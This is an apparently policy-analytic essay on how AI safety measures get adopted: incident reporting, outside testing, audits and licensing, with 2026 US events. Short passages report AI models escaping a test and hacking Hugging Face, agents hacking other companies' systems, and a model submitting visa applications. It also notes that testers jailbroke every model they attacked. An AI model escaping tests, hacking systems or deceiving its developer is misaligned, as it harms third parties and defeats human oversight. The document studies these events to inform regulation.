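One objection is that problems may themselves arrive in bursts, in which case even a government that responds to each one in exact proportion will have an uneven record. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* shows that the usual argument for normally distributed inputs holds only if their spread stays constant over time, and gives the example of a major opinion-survey question whose spread changed.

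Suppose a government has no friction. In nine years out of ten, the problems it faces follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the tenth, a turbulent year, they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The combined record still has a kurtosis of about 16.5, in the same range as many of the figures that researchers attribute to friction.

Baumgartner and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that all the institutions in one country face the same events, so events cannot explain the differences among them. This supports the contrast between budgets and everything else well, but it gives less support for ranking laws above executive orders, since the two tie on the more robust American measure.

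Bandwagons can also produce jumps, because some legislators back a cause only after others have. Both research teams concede that their data cannot separate this effect from friction. Shockley argues more broadly that the theory describes how policy changes without identifying the cause. He would attribute the change to policy entrepreneurs, the advocates who also connect the streams in Kingdon's framework.

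The theory therefore gives good reason to think that a proposal can fail for years and then pass suddenly, but it does not predict when. Jones and his co-authors compare policy jumps to earthquakes, whose sizes follow a regular pattern although nobody can forecast a particular one.

### Change by small additions

Other political scientists think a focus on jumps misses much of the change that matters. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the example of the British House of Lords. Reformers limited its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most hereditary members around 2000. No single reform abolished the old chamber, but it went from being a stronghold of the aristocracy to being a significant defender of civil liberties.

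Mahoney and Thelen's "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" distinguishes four kinds of change. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, and layering adds new rules alongside the old. In conversion, officials or challengers put an existing rule to a new use. Drift happens when a rule stays the same but changed conditions alter its effect. For example, a law that covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will apply to more companies as computing becomes cheaper, even if legislators never amend it.

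The kind of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the current rules can veto changes and how much discretion officials have in applying those rules. Strong vetoes and little discretion favor layering, because people who can protect an old rule often cannot prevent an addition to it. Strong vetoes and wide discretion make drift likely. Weak vetoes favor conversion when officials have wide discretion and displacement when they have little.

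Congress deliberately gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission little power in 1964. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world. This is an encouraging precedent for accepting a weak AI agency now, but an agency without a similarly organized movement behind it and courts willing to extend its reach could easily stay weak.

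Small steps can also add up quickly. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020) summarizes Lindblom's argument that the speed of change is the size of the steps multiplied by their frequency. Eleven yearly increases of about 5.3% would have produced the same 77% rise in Social Security benefits by 1950, and pensioners would have had more money in the meantime. Frequent rule-making is possible in a contested industry too. Weible reports in *Policy Dynamics* that Colorado adopted 55 policies on oil and gas development between 2007 and 2019, some adding requirements and others changing or removing them.

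But this arithmetic works only if each step delivers some of the benefit, as it can with reporting duties. The secrecy agreement among five developers achieves nothing with only four members, so recruiting developers one at a time brings no early gains that might persuade the fifth.

In both accounts, most yearly changes are small. Jones and Baumgartner treat incrementalism as the special case of their model in which officials respond in proportion to problems. The accounts differ on which changes matter. In the American budget data, most of the total change came from the extreme years, whereas Mahoney and Thelen study changes in what a rule does, which can easily go unrecorded in spending data. Someone planning AI policy should allow for both kinds of change, especially when a weak rule gives officials room to do more later.

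### Ranking the routes

A government or a group of companies can adopt the same mechanism by several routes, each requiring different people to agree. The table ranks the main American routes from least to most friction. The order is a judgment, since the studies above measured only two of them, executive orders and federal laws.

| Route | Who must agree | Who can later undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreement | Each participating company | Any participant, by leaving |
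| Agency action | The agency's leaders, using powers they already have | Courts, Congress or new agency leaders |
| Executive order | The president, usually after clearing it with the agencies affected | Courts, Congress or a later president |
| State law | The state legislature and usually the governor | Courts, the legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |
| Federal law | Both houses of Congress and usually the president | Courts or a later Congress |
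| Treaty | Every government whose participation is essential and, in the US, two-thirds of the senators voting | Any party, by withdrawing |

The quicker routes tend to produce less durable rules. A president can sign an order in a day, but a successor can revoke it as quickly. Federal laws take longer to pass and are harder to repeal. The budget studies suggest why, since they found that governments expand into new activities in larger jumps than they withdraw from old ones. If Congress adopts a rule in a rush, the rule and its mistakes may therefore last for years.

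State laws rank below federal ones for political resistance, partly because Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that local decisions mobilize a smaller and less diverse group. The safety-reporting laws in California and New York fit that suggestion. But a governor's veto can still stop a state bill, as Governor Newsom's did with California's SB 1047.

Many mechanisms also need money. An agency may have the legal power to inspect data centers but no inspectors. The studies found the longest periods of stability and the largest jumps in the budget process, so anyone ranking a proposal should consider authorization and funding separately.

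The number of people who must agree is a poor guide to how strongly they will object. A company agreement faces the fewest formal obstacles, but a company won't sign one that ends its main business. It therefore helps to list, for each route, who would lose, how much, and whether any of them could block the proposal. For example, a chip maker can refuse to join a voluntary tracking scheme, but it has no formal vote on a federal tracking law, although it can lobby those who do.

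Some opponents fear unintended consequences rather than a direct loss. Baumgartner calls this the "risky scheme" argument and says it is among the most common and powerful in Washington. A pilot can ease this fear by showing what the side effects are, but it cannot remove a company's financial reason to object. A good result may even make that company fight harder, because the full rule has become more likely. When the objection is financial, exempting small firms or phasing in the costs may win more votes than a pilot.

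Resistance also changes over time. A war or an economic crisis can leave lawmakers with no time for AI, while concern about a related problem can make an AI bill easier to raise. An assessment made a year ago may therefore be wrong even if the proposal has not changed.

### Combining the two tests

For this test, resistance is high if every adequate route to the mechanism requires the consent of a person or group that would lose heavily from it. Otherwise it is low. A voluntary promise may face little resistance, but it is not an adequate route if it fails to bind the one company whose conduct is the problem.

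| | Low resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|
| **A small trial can show its effect** | Pilot it now and extend it if it works. Example: incident reporting by willing developers. | Pilot it by an easier route while drafting the binding rule. Example: compulsory outside testing that large developers oppose. |
| **A small trial cannot show its effect** | Rehearse any procedure that needs practice, then adopt the whole mechanism. Example: a secrecy agreement that all five developers already favor. | Rehearse what a few participants can practice, and keep a full draft ready. Example: a worldwide limit on AI development. |

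The top-right cell requires the most judgment. A voluntary pilot could provide evidence for a compulsory rule, but it would also alert opponents and give them a chance to delay. The pilot is more useful if opponents mainly argue that the rule won't work. If they object mainly to its cost, advocates may do better to spend the year finding votes.

In the bottom-left cell, waiting for a crisis gains nothing. If all five companies want the secrecy agreement, they can sign it together, and a trial with two members would only delay it.

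A high resistance rating should not lead advocates to give up on the ordinary legislative process. The House passed an expansion of Social Security in October 1949, after ten years of failed bills. An adviser looking at that record early in the year would probably have told reformers to wait for a catastrophe. The effort of occasionally reintroducing a bill is small compared with the loss from shelving one that could pass, and each attempt shows whether the same people still object.

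## Reporting, outside testing and audits

Incident reporting, outside testing and audits all do well on the first test. Each does some good even at a single company, and a government can withdraw any of them later. None forbids any work, so a developer has little reason to move its projects abroad to escape them.

Compulsory audits have met more resistance than reporting or outside testing. Developers have volunteered for outside testing since 2024, and several states have made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits. An early draft of SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, also required them, but legislators removed the requirement.

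### What each one involves

An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. The developer states the date of the incident, why it qualifies, what happened in plain words, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a company can describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers.

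In outside testing, a government institute or private specialist gets access to a model, ideally before its release. The testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its score with those of earlier models. They also try to get past its safeguards, then send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the company as well as the model. They would see the model's internal workings and training process, the company's allocation of computing power and its records of safety decisions, and they would interview staff. One reason is that a model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality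 agreement.

### What outside testers have found

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, a difference of only four challenges. The institutes described the work as preliminary and limited by time.

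Searching for specific faults has produced clearer benefits. In July 2025 the American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents could have taken over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of other weaknesses that year.

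By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, and its staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked. Finding one took them about ten minutes for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. This suggests that safeguards can improve quickly, but the comparison covers only two models and can't separate the effect of outside testing from the developers' own efforts.

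None of these exercises was a pilot in the strict sense. The developers did not submit sealed lists of the flaws they already knew about, and nobody had agreed in advance what result would justify making the tests compulsory. The tests therefore show that outsiders can find serious flaws, but not how many of those flaws the developers would have found anyway. The American tests were still voluntary in 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes President Trump's June executive order, which called for a classified set of cyber tests that companies may use.

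### Reporting laws in the states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

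| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main thresholds | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar, after amendments |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
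| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Compliance probably depends more on companies' fear of a public dispute with the state than on the fines.

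The definition of an incident has mattered more than the fine. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law has four categories of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four.

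These near misses are the most important events for a reporting system to collect, and aviation regulators already collect their equivalents. If only deaths have to be reported, there will be very few reports, and they will come too late to prevent the first disaster.

The law was narrow partly because legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Late amendments also limited which employees could claim protection as whistleblowers, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. These limits matter for reporting because an employee may be the only person willing to reveal an incident that managers have decided not to disclose.

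After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. His order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

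The hack changed the positions of a major opponent and a governor, even though it was a warning rather than a catastrophe. It helped that California already had a law to amend and an old bill to borrow from. Other governments copied the first version of the law and may now copy California's corrections. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

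### Reading the incident counts

Officials could easily misread the incident count from a reporting pilot. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a count combines how dangerous a system is, how much people use it, and how often anyone reports what went wrong. A rise in the count could come from any of these.

Suppose that developers run AI agents for a billion hours in the first year of a pilot. There are 100 incidents, and staff report 20% of them, so the regulator receives 20 reports. The next year, use triples, incidents double to 200, and staff who now trust the reporting system report 60% of them. The regulator receives 120 reports, six times as many as before, even though incidents per hour have fallen by a third. A legislator who saw only the reports would conclude that the agents had become much less safe.

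California collects better data on driverless cars. It requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision, and it also collects the cars' mileage, so analysts can calculate a collision rate. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with a public database built from media coverage. The database held 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months, and its reports lagged the events by 170 days on average. For frontier models, the equivalent of mileage might be hours of agent use, but SB 53's incident reports do not include that figure.

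Regulators can also estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose developers report 30 incidents, outside researchers independently find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers have reported 12 of the researchers' 20, or 60%. If they report other incidents at the same rate, the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate cases of a disease. For AI incidents, it tends to underestimate the total because the most conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists.

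When developers disclose incidents late, other companies cannot fix a shared weakness they have not heard about. In October 2026 a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report rogue behavior and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the instruction followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force warned it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, will build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other failures.

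The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days to settle the government's approach end in mid-February 2027. That is enough time to test a reporting form and see how quickly companies respond, but not to show whether reporting reduces accidents.

### The December deadline for auditors

The White House's move toward audits began with a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked other companies' systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signing companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the results. The signatories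 also said it might make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and they accepted a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. Each company also promised to have its own safety-monitoring team by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will also announce a plan by 31 December for technical controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan also lists a deadline of 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for those controls.

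The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor could help write them, but would then be judging its own advice. The six large companies also have only four weeks to find qualified firms in a young industry, so they may choose whoever is available. A contract signed on 31 December would meet the deadline even if it let the auditor see very little.

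### Four levels of audit

"External audit" can mean anything from a short document review to a months-long investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
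| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Audits also go out of date because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. A conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would prompt a fresh review, and automated monitoring would cover the faster changes in between.

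Independence is harder to secure because the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and making people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies.

The plan for reaching the higher levels does not rely on a catastrophe. Government buyers would require audits, particularly for AI used in health and defense. Insurers would clarify which AI risks their policies cover. This should give developers a financial reason to prove that they are careful. Leading companies would pilot AAL-3 methods first and AAL-4 methods later. Pilots are sensible here because a trial with even one willing developer could show whether an auditor can check a claim without exposing trade secrets.

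Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This part of the plan may be harder to achieve without a crisis. Financial audits were already routine in 2002, but it took accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom for Congress to create the board and give auditors a strong supervisor.

### What companies still control

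Any participant can leave a voluntary arrangement, and it has most reason to leave when an audit is about to reveal something damaging. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the September accord. The embarrassment of withdrawing may be enough to keep companies in the accord while public attention is high, but this is less likely to work once attention has moved elsewhere.

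Companies that continue to allow outside testing still set most of its terms. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders usually get confidential access through individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A team given three days with a model will probably find fewer flaws than one given two months. If the published summary omits the time allowed, readers may take the shorter list of flaws as a sign of a safer model.

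A bad finding does not stop a release either. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, but Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the institutes published this result. The institutes had no power to delay the release, though it may have done little harm because the model was far less capable than current ones.

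A company may not act on a weakness even when its own staff know about it. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about security at OpenAI went unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack. An outside auditor might have taken these concerns to the board, and a reporting duty might have brought them to a regulator. Neither could have made the company act without a further legal power, such as the power to refuse a license.

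### The argument over compulsion

Campaigners conclude that the duties should be compulsory. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that developers are in a race that leads them to make unsafe decisions, while the public bears the consequences. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race will reduce the harm. By this reasoning, voluntary audits are least effective for the developers who most need them, because those most willing to compromise on safety are also the most likely to refuse.

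The public seems to share the worry. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Campaigners also want scrutiny of the government's own reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls on the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress can use it in writing a law.

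The companies reply that they are already acting and that the accord is only a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies are also creating technology to make AI safer. Trump defended self-policing by saying that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as balancing regulation with the freedom innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

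The companies' case is strongest against a law that prescribes particular tests, because the tests could soon be out of date and companies might train their models to pass them. The case is much weaker against a duty to admit a qualified auditor who chooses the methods. The models' complexity is a reason to give auditors more access and time, since the companies' own staff can examine the same models.

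Governments can pilot incident reporting now. The most useful trial would have developers add near misses and hours of use to what they already report. Compulsory audits face more resistance, so the evidence for them will have to come from voluntary audits.

The six audits due under the accord could provide much of that evidence if all the companies accepted the same assurance level and gave their auditors the same minimum access. Each auditor could also have an AI agent break a few rules harmlessly, without warning the safety team, and record how many violations the company's controls caught and how quickly. If two companies caught nine out of ten and another caught three, legislators could judge the need for a common standard much better than they could from six assurances that the controls were adequate.

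## Licensing of advanced AI models

A licensing authority can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, while an auditor can only report the danger. Developers therefore have more to lose from licensing than from audits, and a government cannot see the full effect of licensing until it refuses someone a license. Most of the steps before a refusal are easier to pilot.

### The parts of a license

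A licensing scheme has six parts. A threshold determines which models need a license. The developer of such a model submits an application with evidence that the model is safe, testers check the evidence, and an official decides whether to grant the license. A developer that disagrees with the decision can appeal, and one that releases the model without a license pays a penalty.

| Part | A limited trial | What the trial would leave unknown |
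|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Apply it to existing models, and count the harmless ones it catches and the dangerous ones it misses | Whether developers would design models to stay below it |
| Application | Ask two developers to prepare one for an existing model, and record the staff hours | Whether they would be as frank with a release at stake |
| Test | Continue voluntary testing by government institutes | Whether reluctant developers would give enough access |
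| Decision | Issue a shadow license, which records a decision but does not bind the developer | How officials would decide under pressure |
| Appeal | Let a developer contest a shadow refusal before a panel, and time the process | Whether courts would uphold a real refusal |
| Penalty | None, since a pretend fine deters nobody | Whether the penalty is high enough |

The threshold is the easiest part of licensing to pilot because it needs only records. It is usually set by training computation, which a regulator can estimate before training starts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this measure a screen rather than a definition of risk. A developer can keep a training run just under the threshold, and later fine-tuning can give a model new abilities without crossing it. Checking the threshold against past models would show how often these problems have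 mattered.

A shadow license would be the most informative pilot. For each new model, the agency would record by a fixed deadline whether it would have approved the release, seal the decision, and let the release go ahead. Officials could then see what happened to the models they would have refused. Under a real license they would rarely find out, because nobody can observe how an unreleased model would have behaved in use.

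Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each release two major models a year, so the agency makes 20 shadow decisions in two years. It refuses four models and approves 16. Within six months of release, users find serious flaws in three of the four refused models and two of the 16 approved ones. A binding license would have stopped three of the five flawed models, but also one sound one. An agency that picked its four refusals at random would do this well only about 3% of the time. Twenty decisions can therefore provide some evidence about an agency's judgment, whereas the comparison of accident rates described earlier would take thousands of developer-years.

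The trial has two weaknesses. Developers have little reason to lobby against a refusal that has no consequences for them, so officials would not learn how well they resist pressure. And if the reviewers found an urgent danger, they would have to warn the developer at once, which would spoil the comparison for that model.

A government could also make the license binding but limit it at first to one risk, such as help with cyberattacks, or to the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a version of the second approach in the July draft of the FRONTIER Act. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to retain a government-licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. A licensing law with a sunset clause would test every part of the system,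 including the penalty, but Congress would have to pass it first.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed another sequence, with compulsory testing first and licensing later. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part. Under the text of the U.S. Senate bill, the department would then use the results to recommend standards and licensing requirements. Compulsory testing avoids the problem of unusually cooperative volunteers, but Congress must pass a law before anyone can learn from it.

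### The American episode of 2026

The Trump administration began controlling the release of AI models in 2026 without planning to test a license. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. The White House prepared an executive order in late May, abruptly postponed it, and issued a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), President Trump rejected that draft out of concern that it would stifle innovation, and the final order allowed up to 30 days.

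Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order's procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to assess a model's hacking abilities and decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The order does not define these partners or say when everyone else may use the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

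On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Customers regained access on 1 July.

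On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting access at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

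Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review and that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that in mid-October nobody outside the process could say exactly which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

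### Why the episode was a poor pilot

The episode showed officials that they could get a frontier model withdrawn almost at once, but that export controls were a blunt way to do it, since a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans. Banks, universities and health systems learned that a government decision could remove an important supplier without warning. OpenAI's limited launch suggests that a company will take a voluntary request seriously when a competitor has just lost its products, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

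But the public still cannot tell whether the reviews made anyone safer. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the government found with what the developers already knew. Officials also did not announce a date for judging the results.

Some secrecy is sensible because developers can train for a published test and attackers can learn from it. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long combined public thresholds, such as key length, with classified assessment methods. AI reviewers could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

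Officials acted against Anthropic after a release and against OpenAI before one. Because they published no criteria, nobody can tell whether they treated similar risks alike, so the two cases are not evidence about any rule that Congress might adopt. Likewise, the government had not explained how it chose the roughly 100 organizations that had early access.

The lack of an appeal also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. When a developer contests a refusal, the agency has to defend its evidence to someone who did not make the decision, which exposes some mistakes. De Mooy wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and release by default if the review period expires. The 2026 procedure did not specify when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires.

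### Licensing without a catastrophe

The episode refutes the strongest version of the claim that licensing needs a crisis, because officials restricted models for what they could do, before anyone had used them to cause mass harm. Mythos was at most a warning shot, though someone who counts any clear threat of large harm as a crisis could reasonably include it.

It does not show that a demonstration will lead Congress to pass a licensing law. The administration acted through an order and an export directive, neither of which needed lawmakers' votes. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

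American drug law is the classic case of licensing after disaster. A bill to strengthen it had been before Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. In June 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

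That law created only a partial license, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each resubmission restarted the 60 days. She was still keeping the drug off the American market in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his reform bill gained broad support only after the public learned of the danger. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

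Even in this case, Congress built the license in pieces over 24 years, and each disaster helped a reform that was already under way. De Mooy's proposal for release by default would protect developers from endless review, but a similar rule in 1960 left the public depending on one reviewer's willingness to keep finding an application incomplete. A safer AI rule would allow one extension with written reasons and require the agency to go to court for anything longer.

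The aviation industry, by contrast, accepted federal certification without a civil airline disaster forcing it to. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licenses for pilots and airworthiness certificates for aircraft. The industry itself wanted them because passengers, insurers and investors were wary of a dangerous business with no common safety rules. Accidents still played some part, as the presidential board that endorsed federal regulation met in 1925 after a Navy airship crashed and Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused military leaders of negligence.

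*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the Federal Aviation Administration as an institution that a catastrophe produced, since the government created it after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The collision led to a stronger agency, but federal officials had already been certifying aircraft for about 30 years, under a licensing system introduced with the industry's support.

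AI companies have some of the same reasons as airlines to want a license. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. But the incentive is probably weaker than in aviation. A plane crash kills an airline's own customers and frightens the rest, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not be the developer's customers.

China shows that a government can introduce a form of approval quickly without a disaster. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register before launch. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But Chinese regulators face far fewer veto points than an American agency, and the assessments have concentrated on politically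 sensitive and other prohibited content. The example therefore shows that officials can process many applications, but it is little evidence of whether they can recognize a dangerous capability.

The EU also acted without an AI disaster, but it does not require developers to get a license before releasing a model. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. This is closer to the filing duty that an American government could pilot first.

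### What American law allows

A president alone cannot create a compulsory license. The June order invoked no statute, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no statutory basis. The action against Anthropic relied on export-control powers, but Congress did not design those powers for deciding whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use.

Congress could grant the authority, but Mark and Scher think it would have to do so explicitly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. They consider slow rulemaking the largest obstacle to licensing, since the technology may change before officials finish a rule.

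Licensing also raises a free speech problem, because American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export, and in effect to publish, his encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains unsettled.

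Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to permit a license for releasing models, even if some speech is involved, provided that it has procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide within a short fixed period, go to court to justify a refusal, and get a prompt judicial ruling. A deadline and an appeal, which the 2026 framework lacked, could therefore help a statute survive a legal challenge. They could also make its results easier to evaluate.

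A law against publishing dangerous AI research would be harder to defend in court. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a discovery will lead to.

### The three federal bills

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

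| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No general requirement | Required for advanced models | No general license, but the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Applied through the decision to approve | Set by the government and binding |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
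| Stage reached | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

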